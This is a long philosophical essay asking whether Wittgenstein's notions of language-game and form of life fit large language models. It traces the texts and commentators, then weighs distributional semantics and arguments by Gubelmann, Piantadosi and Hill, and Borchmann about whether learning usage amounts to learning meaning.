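# Wittgenstein's language-game and form of life as descriptions of large language models

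## Language-game and form of life in Wittgenstein's writings

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) was an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge. His early book, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, treats language as a system of propositions that picture facts. *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, treats it as something people do in the course of other activities. Two terms from the later book are now widely used outside it. A *language-game* (Sprachspiel) is a way of using words together with the actions they belong to, such as giving orders, greeting or reporting. A *form of life* (Lebensform) is, roughly, the shared way of living and acting within which a language has meaning. Readers have argued for more than half a century over whether he meant something biological by this, something cultural or both.

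The expressions "language-game" and "form of life" now appear in arguments about large language models, the computer programs behind today's chatbots. Such a model learns to write from an enormous amount of human writing, without having taken part in the buying, quarrelling, praying and house-building that gave rise to it. Wittgenstein's concepts seem to fit this case well, but people draw opposite conclusions from them. They disagree about both the models and Wittgenstein. The disagreement about Wittgenstein is older, and it rests on few enough texts to examine one by one.

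### Words as names, language as a calculus

The first numbered remark of *Philosophical Investigations* quotes Augustine on how he learned to talk. Adults named a thing and turned towards it, and he gathered from their faces and gestures what they wanted to point out. In time he used the same sounds to express his own wishes. Wittgenstein finds in this a general picture of language in which words name objects, sentences combine names, and the meaning of a word is the object it stands for. He thinks the picture fits part of language, and that anyone who takes it for the whole is probably thinking of words like "table" and "bread" and assuming the other kinds of word need no separate explanation.

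In his first counter-example, someone hands a shopkeeper a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", finds "red" on a chart next to a colour sample, then recites the numbers up to five and takes out one apple of the right colour at each number. He uses each of the three words in a different way. Wittgenstein imagines being asked what the word "five" means, and replies that no such thing came into the story, only how the shopkeeper used the word. Later he lists exclamations ("Water!", "Help!", "Ow!") and asks whether the reader still wants to call these names of objects.

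Naming also depends on more than a name and a thing, because to learn what something is called, one must already be able to do something with the name. If someone points at two nuts and says "That is called 'two'", the learner may conclude that "two" is the name of this group of nuts. If someone shows a learner the king in chess and says "This is the king", the words explain the piece only if the learner already knows what a piece in a game is.

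The picture of words as names is related to a more technical conception of language as a calculus, which P. M. S. Hacker, one of the principal commentators on the *Investigations*, finds in the logicians Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell and in the *Tractatus* (*Forms of Life*, 2015). On this conception, a language is the set of sentences that definitions and formal rules can generate. The meaning of a sentence lies in its truth-conditions, the way things would have to be for it to be true, and we understand a sentence by working out its meaning from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. By Hacker's account, Wittgenstein attacks four assumptions behind this conception in remarks 18 to 25: that language has an essence, that every proposition must have at least two parts, that propositions serve to describe, and that every sentence, even an order, has something true or false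 hidden in it. Wittgenstein replies to the last that one could write "It is raining" as "Is it raining? Yes!", and nobody would conclude that every assertion contains a question.

The rule-based programs of early artificial intelligence came close to being calculi in Hacker's sense, with definitions and rules of combination that a programmer wrote down. Programmers do not write these for language models, so the arguments against the calculus do not settle what such models do. The models gain no support from the fact that these arguments do not apply to them.

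### The builders' language

In remark 2 Wittgenstein invents a language for which Augustine's description is right. A builder, A, is building with blocks, pillars, slabs and beams, and an assistant, B, has to pass him the stones in the order he needs them. Their language consists of the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". A calls out a word, and B brings the stone that he has learned to bring at that call. Wittgenstein asks the reader to conceive of this as a complete primitive language. Harris, in *Wittgenstein on 'Primitive' Languages*, dates the example at least as far back as the 1930s, well before the book appeared.

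Each of the four words goes with a kind of stone, as the naming picture suggests, but that pairing does not tell anyone what to do with the word. When A calls "Slab!", he is giving an order, and B shows whether he has understood by what he brings. Wittgenstein imagines a tribe that has only this language and brings up its children to perform these actions, use these words as they do so, and react in this way to the words of others. He calls this teaching training, not explanation, because the child cannot yet ask what a thing is called. When the teacher points at a slab and says "slab", the child learns to associate the word with the thing, but the same pointing with different instruction would have produced a quite different understanding. Wittgenstein compares this to a brake-lever, which is a brake-lever only in conjunction with the rest of the mechanism and is not even a lever when detached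 from it.

In remark 8 he extends the builders' language with letters of the alphabet that serve as number-words, the words "there" and "this" used with a pointing gesture, and colour samples. A calls "d–slab–there", shows a sample and points. B takes one slab of that colour for each letter up to "d" and carries them to the place. In remark 21, B also reports how many slabs lie in a pile, so "Five slabs" can be a report or an order. Tone of voice and facial expression will probably differ between the two, but Wittgenstein asks the reader to suppose that they are the same. The difference then lies only in the part that uttering the words plays in the language-game.

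### Language-game, use and family resemblance

Wittgenstein introduces the term "language-game" in remark 7 and applies it to several things within a few lines. He first uses it for the games by which children learn their native language, and says the builders' exchange could be one of them. He will sometimes call a whole primitive language a language-game, and naming the stones or repeating words after a teacher might also count. Finally, he uses the term for "the whole, consisting of language and the activities into which it is woven". Most later writers have this last, broadest sense in mind, and it matters most for language models because it includes the activities in the game. In this sense, the builders' language-game includes the stones and the carrying as well as the four words.

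Remark 23 gives examples of language-games: giving orders and acting on them, constructing an object from a description, reporting an event and speculating about it, testing a hypothesis, acting in a play, telling a joke, translating, and "requesting, thanking, cursing, greeting, praying". There are countless others, and new ones come into existence while old ones are forgotten. Remark 18 compares our language to an ancient city, a maze of little streets surrounded by newer suburbs such as the notations of chemistry and the infinitesimal calculus.

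Wittgenstein argues in remark 40 that the meaning of a name cannot be its bearer. When a Mr N.N. dies, the bearer of the name dies, but if the name's meaning died with him, the sentence "Mr N.N. is dead" would make no sense. In remark 43 he explains the word "meaning" as follows: "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". The slogan "meaning is use" comes from this remark but omits the first half of the sentence, where Wittgenstein restricts the explanation to "a large class of cases" in which we employ the word "meaning" and says that it does not hold for all of them. He adds that people sometimes explain the meaning of a name by pointing to its bearer. An argument about language models that requires meaning to be use in every case therefore cannot cite remark 43 as support.

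In the builders' example, the use of "slab" is what A and B do with the word on the site. A written corpus instead preserves the pattern of which words occur together, which can be called "usage". Much of the dispute over language models is about how much one can learn about use from usage.

At remark 65 Wittgenstein lets an objector complain that he has talked about all sorts of language-games without saying what is essential to one, and so to language. He admits this, and answers that the phenomena we call language have no one thing in common but are related to one another in many different ways. He uses games as an example, and tells the reader to look at them instead of assuming that they must have a common feature. Board-games share a good deal with card-games, but some features drop out and others appear. Many games have winners and losers, but patience has no competing players, and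 a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it again is playing a game that nobody wins. Chess and tennis both take skill, but not the same skill. Wittgenstein calls this network of overlapping similarities *family resemblances*, because build, features, eye colour, gait and temperament overlap in the same way among relatives. He compares such a concept to a thread whose strength does not depend on any one fibre running through its whole length.

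Wittgenstein dismisses as playing with a word the objection that games do share something, namely the list of all these similarities joined by "or". He also holds that the concept of a game is useful without a boundary, though one can draw a boundary for a special purpose. Tennis has rules, but none for how high one may throw the ball, and people could measure a length in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 cm.

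A person's conversation with a chatbot may lack some feature and still be a language-game, since many undoubted language-games may lack that feature too. Pointing to a likeness doesn't show that the conversation is a language-game either, because almost anything resembles a conversation in some respect. One has to compare cases in detail and say for what purpose one is drawing the line.

### The five places where Lebensform occurs

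Wittgenstein rarely uses the expression "form of life", despite the large literature on it. Anna Boncompagni, who traced each occurrence back to his manuscripts in *Elucidating Forms of Life* (2015), counts five in the *Investigations*. Hacker counts three, because he leaves out two that appear in the second part of the first edition. In their 2009 edition, he and Joachim Schulte dropped the division into parts and renamed the second part *Philosophy of Psychology – A Fragment*, because they found no written evidence that Wittgenstein meant the material for the *Investigations*.

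The phrase "form of life" first appears in the *Philosophical Investigations* in remark 19. Wittgenstein finds it easy to picture people whose whole language is battlefield orders and reports, or questions with some means of answering yes and no, "and to imagine a language means to imagine a form of life". Hacker doubts that such people are so easy to picture. He asks whether they hunt in silence, and why "Look out!" would be in place during a battle but not in the kitchen. He thinks the weakness is harmless, since Wittgenstein simplified to make his point clear. An earlier version of the sentence is in the *Brown Book*, which Wittgenstein dictated in English in 1934–35. There he imagined a people with no common word for light blue and dark blue, who called the one "Cambridge" and the other "Oxford", and wrote that to imagine a language means to imagine a culture. Boncompagni found the first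 use of *Lebensform* in Wittgenstein's 1936 German revision of that text, where it replaced "culture". Her later book, *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life*, suggests that he changed the word because "culture" may miss the practical, everyday side of what people do when they use words.

The second occurrence is in remark 23, the one with the list of language-games. Wittgenstein writes there that he uses the word "language-game" to emphasise that speaking a language is "part of an activity, or of a form of life". In a draft from the end of 1936, "or of a form of life" is an afterthought. Wittgenstein went over his student Rush Rhees's English translation of the early remarks, and Boncompagni reports that he approved "way of living" for *Lebensform* in both places. In remark 23 he added "of human beings". The approved wording helps dispel the air of mystery that "form of life" has acquired in English.

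In the third, remark 241, Wittgenstein answers someone who suspects him of making truth a matter of majority opinion. He replies that what people say is true or false, and that they agree in their language, which is agreement "not in opinions, but rather in form of life". Hacker explains this through measurement. People may all accept that a certain ruler is one metre long, but this agreement is useless unless they also agree in how to lay the ruler against a thing and read off a length. They show this second agreement in what they do. And if they all measured in the same way but never got the same results, measuring would come to an end. In a 1938 draft, Wittgenstein had asked how we all come to apply a rule in the same way, and answered that we do so through training, discipline and the forms of our life.

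The fourth passage is the first remark of the fragment. Wittgenstein says that a dog believes his master is at the door, but asks whether the dog can also believe that his master will come the day after tomorrow. He then asks whether only creatures that talk can hope, and answers that hope requires mastery of a language because its manifestations are "modifications of this complicated form of life". An earlier draft has "pattern of life" instead of "form of life". Hacker concedes that a dog wagging its tail beside the fridge seems to hope for its dinner. He defends Wittgenstein by arguing that to hope in the full sense, one must have grasped that one can hope only for what one takes to be possible and not inevitable. Nobody hopes to meet Julius Caesar tomorrow, or hopes that Wednesday will follow Tuesday.

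The most quoted remark is 345 of the fragment, where Wittgenstein writes that "what has to be accepted, the given", is, one might say, forms of life. Danièle Moyal-Sharrock points out in *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life, Patterns of Life, and Ways of Living* (2015) that he is asking where testing stops. If ink and paper changed in strange ways, we could not calculate with them, but we could find out that they had changed only by relying on memory and other means of calculation, and how would we test those? In a version from November 1946, where he tried "facts of living" as an alternative to "forms of life", Wittgenstein listed what he had in mind: that we punish certain actions, give orders, render accounts, describe colours, and take an interest in other people's feelings.

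The expression was also in use in German long before Wittgenstein, as Hacker and Boncompagni both document. Physiologists wrote of animal forms of life, and Wilhelm von Humboldt connected the term with the customs of people who share a language. In 1905 the Viennese author Alfred Wechsler published *Lebensformen*, a book on manners, fashion and dining. Both the biological and the cultural sense were in circulation, so Wittgenstein may have seen no need to explain the term.

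### One form of life or many

Boncompagni sorts interpretations of "form of life" along two axes. The first is whether there is a single human form of life (monism) or many (pluralism). The second is whether a form of life is something one can find and describe in the world, as an anthropologist or a biologist would (the empirical reading), or a condition that must already hold for anything to make sense to us at all (the transcendental reading, a term from Immanuel Kant). People tend to pair the empirical reading with pluralism and the transcendental reading with monism, but Boncompagni shows that all four combinations have defenders.

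| | Many forms of life | One human form of life |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Max Black, Naomi Scheman, Norman Malcolm | J. F. M. Hunter; in some respects Stanley Cavell and Newton Garver |
| Transcendental | Nicholas Gier, Bernard Williams | Jonathan Lear, Lynne Rudder Baker |

Hacker is close to the empirical pluralists, but he gives the term "form of life" less weight. He argues that it is not a technical term and adds little to Wittgenstein's larger idea that language is an activity belonging to a community's ways of living. To the extent that it refers to anything, it refers to cultures, so people in different epochs, with different educations, concerns and languages, have different forms of life. Hacker says the Elizabethans did not share ours, but also that such questions have no answer unless they are asked for a particular purpose. On his reading, what looks like biology in Wittgenstein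 is often custom that has become second nature. We find it natural to go on counting past a thousand, for example, but some societies counted only "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, many".

Garver holds nearly the reverse, that there is one human form of life, to which many language-games belong. On his view, the only other forms of life are those of animals and of the imaginary tribes Wittgenstein invents, and the capacity to use language determines the human one. Commentators disagree about how biological Garver's view is. Moyal-Sharrock reads it as purely biological and objects that a form of life determined by language must already include culture. Boncompagni takes his "natural history" to include the cultural side of human behaviour from the start.

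Cavell accepts both a vertical, biological sense of "form of life", which separates human life from the lives of other creatures, and a horizontal, ethnological sense, which separates one human society from another. In a late passage quoted in Laugier's *Wittgenstein. Ordinary Language as Lifeform*, he describes the two axes as crossing and calls each irreducible. Moyal-Sharrock sides with him and borrows Gertrude Conway's formulation that there is one human form of life and there are many forms of human life. Eating, sleeping, feeling pain and talking belong to the one human form of life, while practices that only some people share, such as holding elections or reading the future in a chicken's entrails, belong to the many forms of human life. She also warns against treating a language-game as a form of life, since speaking is only part of a form of life according to remark 23. Her example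 is the sentence "Don't cry", which presupposes the general fact that human beings sometimes cry, but can be consolation in one way of living and a reprimand in another, where men must not cry.

Wittgenstein's texts from the 1930s, when *Lebensform* replaces "culture", favour Hacker's reading, and he can also point to the plural in remark 345. He quotes a manuscript line, which he finds obscure, according to which even the devil in hell has a form of life, and this is hard to reconcile with a biological reading. But the remark about the dog contrasts creatures that talk with one that does not, and there all talking humans seem to share a single form of life. Boncompagni proposes that Wittgenstein's view moved from a plural and empirical one in the 1930s towards a single form of life, with transcendental overtones, in his last notes. This accounts for the evidence better than choosing one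 reading for all periods. It also means that Hacker's denial of any uniquely human form of life goes further than his evidence, which shows only that Wittgenstein often had cultures in mind.

### What the readings would make of a machine

These commentators were arguing about Wittgenstein, not computers, so the consequences for machines have to be inferred from their positions. Hunter understands a form of life as something typical of a living being, so a machine that is not alive has none, however well it talks. For Garver, the capacity for language marks out the human form of life. A large language model appears to have this capacity but has no natural history, and it is neither an animal nor an imaginary tribe. Garver would have to deny that the capacity is real or add an entry to his list of forms of life.

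On the cultural reading, biology is no longer the obstacle, and the question is whether the machine takes part in a way of living, that is, whether it has had an education, has interests and concerns, and has relations with other people. Hacker describes man as "a cultural animal", so he would probably be reluctant to say that a machine does. But his point about the Elizabethans applies to machines too. Whether a machine shares our form of life may have no answer until somebody says what depends on it.

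A model that has learned from text can pick up a great deal along Cavell's horizontal axis, for instance how a condolence letter differs from a complaint, or how politeness varies between countries. Along the vertical axis it has nothing of its own, neither hunger nor childhood nor a body that tires. The two axes are connected, since the customs of mourning, for example, are customs of creatures that die. It is therefore doubtful whether the model can have the horizontal half of a form of life without the vertical half.

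Of the transcendental readings, Lear's compares a form of life to an "I think" in the plural, "we are so minded". If Lear is right, nobody can list the features of the human form of life from outside it and check a machine against the list, because the checking already relies on that form of life. At most, one could ask whether people find that they can make sense of the machine as they do of one another. Williams's reading allows for more than one such "we", and so in principle for a machine whose world we could see only through our own.

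Boncompagni reads "form of life" as a methodological reminder. On this reading, Wittgenstein used the term to draw attention to the connections between speaking a language and being the particular animals we are, in communities held together by habit, education and norms, rather than to explain what a form of life is. If so, it is better to ask which of those connections are missing when the speaker is a machine, and what difference each missing one makes to the words, than to ask whether the model has a form of life.

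### How a language model is made

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions or more adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next *token*, which may be a whole word, a fragment of a word, or a punctuation mark. A separate program splits all text into tokens from a fixed list before it reaches the network.

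In *pretraining*, developers gather a vast corpus of web pages, books, computer code and other text, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The penalty for a prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. After each batch of text, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and this continues over trillions of tokens. Nobody programs in a dictionary or a grammar. The resulting network can continue almost any text plausibly, but it will follow a question with five more questions, as in an exam paper, as readily as with an answer.

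In *fine-tuning*, the developers train the network further towards behaviour they prefer. They show it examples of good replies. They also let it produce replies, have people or other models score them, and adjust the parameters to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring by checking the answer or running the code.

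A chatbot's network takes in the conversation so far and the company's standing instructions, then produces a reply one token at a time. Each new token joins the text from which the network predicts the next. The parameters normally stay fixed throughout. An *agent* uses the same kind of model, but the software around it treats certain outputs as commands to search the web, run a program, send a message or change a file. The software carries out each command, such as deleting the old copies of a document at a user's request, and adds the result to the text. The model continues from there, sometimes for many hundreds of steps.

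## The view that learning how words are used is learning what they mean

A network trained to predict the next token is never given the meaning of a word as a separate item. Its corpus may contain definitions, but nobody teaches it the word "slab" by showing it a slab. Many critics conclude that it has learned words without their meanings, and Wittgenstein offers a reply. In his story of the shopkeeper, he imagines someone asking what "five" means and answers that only the word's use was in question. If the meaning of a word is, for a large class of cases, its use, and a model has learned that use from more examples than anyone could read in a lifetime, then in those cases there is no further meaning for it to learn.

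This argument assumes that the written record shows how people use words, and that the models have learned what it shows. The second assumption was doubtful a few years ago but is now hard to dispute. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) points out that his five-year-old speaks very well without being able to draw a parse tree or say what makes a sentence ungrammatical, and he thinks we should judge models in the same way. If a model passes the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations and has to tell the machine from the person, but fails an exam in Chomskyan syntax, he counts that against the syntax, not the model. "What counts is use!", he writes. Lupyan is arguing with other linguists and does not discuss Wittgenstein, but that sentence sums up the view.

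Researchers were divided when the current debate began. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of specialists in natural language processing, the field that produced these models. About half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Distributional semantics

The idea that a word's meaning can be found from the words around it is older than neural networks, and part of it goes back to Wittgenstein. Margaret Masterman attended his 1933–34 course, the notes from which became the *Blue Book*. In 1955 she founded the Cambridge Language Research Unit, which worked on machine translation, and she based her approach on meaning and thesauri when most linguists were about to turn to syntax. In *Witgenstein's influence on artificial intelligence*, Molino and Tagliabue (2023) trace a line from her to today's models, though they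 admit that parts of it are speculative.

The American linguist Zellig Harris (not the Harris who dated the builders' example) reached a similar idea from structural linguistics. His *distributional hypothesis* of 1954 is that expressions that occur in more similar contexts have more similar meanings. The British linguist J. R. Firth supplied the slogan in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Firth cites the *Investigations* in a footnote to that paragraph, but *Back to Bacon*, on the linguistics blog Language Log, points out that the passages he cites are about the nature of meaning in general and its likeness to games.

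In *What company do words keep*, Brunila and LaViolette read Firth and Harris closely and found that their theories diverge in many ways, though textbooks cite the two together as if they had held one theory. Harris's theory concerns only the internal workings of linguistic forms, while Firth's counts the wider situation in which people speak as part of a word's company. Engineers had texts but not the situations they came from, so in practice they adopted Firth's slogan and Harris's method.

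### Counting the neighbours of "slab"

Suppose someone counts how often "slab", "beam" and "joke" occur within a few words of "bring", "heavy" and "tell" in a small collection of texts. The figures here are invented.

| | near "bring" | near "heavy" | near "tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| slab | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| beam | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| joke | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Each row is a list of three numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in three-dimensional space. The similarity of two words is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. This is the sum of the products of the rows' matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if the words share no neighbours.

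For "slab" and "beam" the sum is 8×6 + 6×8 + 0×0 = 96. Both arrows have length √(64 + 36) = 10, so the cosine is 96/100 = 0.96. For "slab" and "joke" the sum is 8×1 = 8, the arrow for "joke" has length √82, or about 9.06, and the cosine is about 0.09. The procedure has put the two building materials close together and "joke" apart from them, without using any information about buildings.

On Wittgenstein's building site, though, an assistant who brings a beam when the builder calls "Slab!" has made a mistake, however close the two words are in the table. Adding columns for words such as "floor" and "roof" would separate the two words, and real systems use hundreds of dimensions or more, but each added column would still stand for another word.

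Word2vec, an influential program from 2013, replaced counting with prediction. It learns a vector for each word by guessing words from their neighbours. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word is "queen". But each word has only one vector, so the vector for "bank" mixes riverbanks with lenders. A modern model starts with a vector for each token and adjusts it in each layer based on the other tokens in the passage, so "slab" ends up with different vectors in "they poured the slab on Tuesday" and "she ate a slab of chocolate". *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) gives the example of "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs". A program that counts sequences of words finds nothing in common between these sentences, but a model that uses learned vectors can find the same pattern in both and extend it to new cases.

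*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues, against some others, that such models are still distributional, because a method is distributional if it derives the meaning of words from how they occur in text, whether by counting or by guessing the next word. That seems right, so the argument over what text leaves out applies to the newest models as much as to the table above.

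### Gubelmann's argument

A program can place words near one another without understanding any of them. Reto Gubelmann's *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* (2023) gives the most detailed argument that models could understand language. Gubelmann asks what criteria people apply when they say that someone understands a language, and whether a machine could meet them.

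Gubelmann starts from the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock's account of intelligence as a skill, shown in how flexibly a creature deals with new situations and how it learns. He treats understanding a language as a special case of intelligence in this sense, and borrows a test from Charles Taylor to decide which tasks belong to it. An ape that has learned to press the button marked "banana", out of 500 others, is not yet using language, because we can describe its success as getting a banana, without mentioning language. If someone asked the ape to describe a banana as vividly as possible, success would consist in finding the right words. Translating passes Taylor's test, and so does judging whether one sentence follows from another. Gubelmann requires a model to do such things about as well as people do.

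A model could do well on language tasks by memorising examples or relying on shallow tricks. Wittgenstein considers a similar doubt about a pupil who is learning to read. On Gubelmann's interpretation, we say that the pupil can read once she gets the words right in a variety of texts that she can't have learned by heart. To show that it understands a language, a model has to handle a variety of tasks as well as texts. Gubelmann imagines a system that translates from Chinese into English as well as a person does, but produces gibberish in the other direction and cannot answer simple questions about a Chinese text. Nobody would say that it understands Chinese. A human translator might also need practice before answering such questions well, so Gubelmann allows a model some further training too.

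Gubelmann adds that the model must learn how to do the new task without a programmer writing the rules. Neural networks do this. In an early translation system, one layer came to link pronouns with the nouns they stand for, though no engineer had designed it to do so. Gubelmann calls this autonomy with a small "a". He reserves the capital for Kant's sense of the word, which includes asking whether a task is worth doing, and he does not claim that any model has it.

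Gubelmann mainly judged BERT, a model that Google researchers published in 2019 and trained to fill in blanks in sentences. Pretraining it took four days on sixteen processors. Fine-tuning it for a test of answering questions about a passage then took half an hour on one processor, about a three-thousandth of the computation. By December 2022, models based on BERT scored 93 on that test, against 89.4 for people, even though the test's makers had added 50,000 questions that only appear to have an answer in the passage. On GLUE, a broader set of language tests, these models scored 91.3, against 87.1 for people. Gubelmann warned that such scores do not show superhuman ability outside the tests.

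He thought these results came close to meeting his criteria, but his verdict was "not yet". One reason was that BERT completed "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ..." with nearly the same words, a mistake nobody who knows English would make. He gave more weight to BERT's need for separate fine-tuning for each task, whereas an adult can go from debating to joking to irony in one conversation. He thought neither problem was an obstacle in principle. Further training had already reduced the negation errors, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, seemed to handle negation well. It could also write a sonnet or continue a story from a short prompt, without fine-tuning in between.

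Today's chatbots have overcome both obstacles. They handle "not", and they can switch from a joke to a contract to a computer program on request. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam and in the 99th on the verbal part of a standard test for graduate schools. He had used the Turing test to show how far the models still had to go, but by 2025 Lupyan could cite an experiment in which one passed it. By the criteria Gubelmann set out in 2023, today's models understand language, so the dispute is now about whether those criteria are right.

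Gubelmann defends these criteria on the ground that we apply no others to people. To find out whether somebody understands the word "pain", we talk to her and see whether she uses it in the right situations. We do not try to inspect her feelings. John Searle held that understanding depends on the causal powers of a brain. Gubelmann answers with Wittgenstein's remark 158, about telling from the brain whether someone can read. To discover which brain processes go with reading, we must already know who can read, and we know this from what people do.

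The weak point is Taylor's test, because success in the builders' exchange can be described without mentioning language, as the arrival of the right stone. By that test, the assistant is in the same position as the ape with its banana button, and what Wittgenstein asked his readers to conceive of as a complete language is not a language. The test suits models because it admits a system that cannot carry anything, but it excludes the kind of use with which the *Investigations* begins. Gubelmann calls his own conception only "loosely" Wittgensteinian and concedes in a note that most Wittgenstein scholars might reject it, since they take understanding to involve a normativity that, for practical purposes, only human beings have.

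In his 2024 paper, Gubelmann gives social norms a larger place. He responds to the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who in 2020 imagined a hyper-intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islanders, learns the patterns of their messages, and then impersonates one of them. They argued that the octopus would fail if a bear attacked the other islander and she asked how to defend herself with sticks, because it had never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Gubelmann replies that the octopus may only need to hear more conversation. If two other islanders talked constantly about keeping bears off with sticks, it could give expert advice without ever encountering a stick.

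This reply is effective against the claim that the octopus must fail at this particular task, but it leaves open whether advice the octopus picked up by listening would still work when something happened that nobody on the cable had ever mentioned. Gubelmann argues more broadly that words have meaning because norms in a social practice govern their correct use, so nobody needs to attach each word to a thing. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) interprets him as holding that such norms leave traces in the training data and that models can learn them. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that people use models within these practices, which is different from the models taking part in them and answering for what they say.

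### Meaning as conceptual role

Another defence of the models has less to do with Wittgenstein. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its *conceptual role*. Their best example is the postage stamp. Stamps could be made of clear glass, be too small to see, or be larger than a house for posting very large parcels, and we would still recognise them as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possible stamps in advance, so we can't have learned the concept as a list of the things the word refers to. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody delivers it. When credit cards changed what paying is, the concept of a stamp changed too, and people knew at once that they could buy stamps with a card.

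They argue that text can teach such relations because people who had the concepts wrote it, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces them. They also appeal to a mathematical result about systems that change over time, which shows that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a many-dimensional system from a record of a single dimension. In their view, text is such a record, a projection of some of the patterns in which people use concepts. As evidence that models recover this structure, they cite a model trained only on text whose representations of colour words reproduced much of the geometry of colours.

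The mathematical analogy shows that the thinness of text is not enough reason to dismiss the idea. But the reconstruction works only under certain conditions, and Piantadosi and Hill do not show that text meets them. They count reference as one optional part of a word's role, important only for some words, and grant that the octopus lacks some of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like. They also say that models don't know the goals and desires that lead people to use words. On this view, a model can partly grasp a word, as people partly grasped "water" before they knew its chemical composition.

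Piantadosi and Hill hold that what a system means can be determined only from the relations among its internal states, not from its training data or architecture. For Gubelmann, as for Wittgenstein, meaning depends on what someone can do with the words. If two models gave the same answers to everything but had differently organised internal states, Piantadosi and Hill would have to allow that the models might mean different things, while Gubelmann would see no difference in meaning.

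### Language as everything said and written

Borchmann, a researcher at the software company Snowflake, avoids the question of how text relates to language by treating them as the same thing. He takes his definition from the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak (1924–2016), who held that language is everything that is said and written, and that frequency of use organises it. On this view, rules are frequent patterns and exceptions are rare ones. Mańczak also held that linguists should test an analysis by synthesis, as chemists do when they show that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen by making it from them. Borchmann argues that language models have passed this test by producing fluent language from the statistics of text, and that theories of grammar in Chomsky's tradition never have.

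If learning how words are used is learning what they mean, then demanding that models connect their words to the world is demanding something other than language. Using "justice" correctly requires mastering its relations to "law", "fairness", "crime" and thousands of other words, and Borchmann thinks it is irrelevant whether we call this human-like understanding. The Hungarian philosopher Kristóf Nyíri expressed a similar view in 1971. In a passage quoted in *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games*, he wrote that a word's meaning depends on its place in the totality of *possible* sentences. The word "possible" matters because nobody can collect all possible sentences, and the sentences people have actually produced may not determine how a word should be used in new ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) makes this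 objection using Saul Kripke's argument that past use of a word always fits more than one rule for its future use.

Mańczak himself did not think that texts were enough. He wrote that to describe language with no reference to anything outside it was to descend into "nebulous darkness". He compared vocabulary to mathematics. One can define most words by means of other words, as one proves most statements from others, but one must take the meaning of some as self-evident, like axioms. "Slab" and "red" look like better candidates for these than "justice" does, so the examples that best suit Borchmann's case are the words least like those Wittgenstein's builders use. He also concedes that existing corpora are very far from the totality of what people say and write. On his definition there is no gap between the use of a word and its record in text, but only because he has defined language without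 the activities that Wittgenstein's broadest definition of a language-game includes.

### Use and usage

Molino and Tagliabue count Wittgenstein among the ancestors of language models, but they also argue that he stressed context mostly to refute the idea that words correspond one to one with objects. On their reading, he did not mean that one can analyse language independently of reality, as word2vec and BERT do. They cite the builders' game as evidence.

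Wittgenstein's German supports the objection that the use of a word includes its purpose. *Meaning as Use, Application, Employment, Purpose, Usefulness* (2025) searches his manuscripts and finds that he connects meaning with the application, purpose and usefulness of signs from the early notebooks to the last writings. English readers mostly know three of his words as "use": *Gebrauch*, *Verwendung*, which can also mean "employment", and *Anwendung*, "application". People employ or apply words for a purpose, and a table of neighbouring words does not record what anyone was trying to achieve.

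Hertzberg, in *In the midst of language*, notes that commentators on "meaning as use" have sometimes understood use as conformity with a usage and sometimes as a function or role, and that hardly anyone has remarked on the difference. The difference matters a good deal for language models. In a footnote to *Black Boxes, Beetles and Beasts* (2025), Ian Ground says we may need to distinguish "use" from "usage", and Beran (2026), in *Alone Together*, contrasts this caution with Gubelmann's optimism. Someone could know every word that occurs near "slab", and how often, without knowing that a builder can call out the word to get one.

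The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, writing about language-games in 1954, made this difference more exact. He distinguished *moves*, which go from one piece of language to another, from *language entry transitions*, which go from the world into language, and *language departure transitions*, which go from language into the world. Inferring "it is heavy" from "it is a slab" is a move. Saying "slab" on seeing one is an entry, and fetching one when somebody calls for it is a departure. A corpus contains an enormous number of moves, but entries and departures appear in it only when somebody writes about them.

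Defenders of the view can best reply that people also write about the actions that accompany words. Manuals explain what to do with things, plays have stage directions, court records report what somebody said and what happened next, and novels do so on almost every page. Wittgenstein's remark 2 itself describes what the assistant does when the builder calls "Slab!". A model that has learned from such writing can say what the assistant should bring, and that the call is an order.

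Christoph Durt and two colleagues (2023) accept that much of meaning lies in common patterns of use, but they argue that the statistics of a corpus reflect only part of meaning, because written words are only one part of language. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) proves a similar claim, that a system that learns only from forms cut off from their context ends up with an impoverished representation of what speakers intend. For example, a speaker may intend "Bring me the stone slab" without saying so in full. A proof of this kind does not establish how large the loss is in practice, which has to be tested on actual models.

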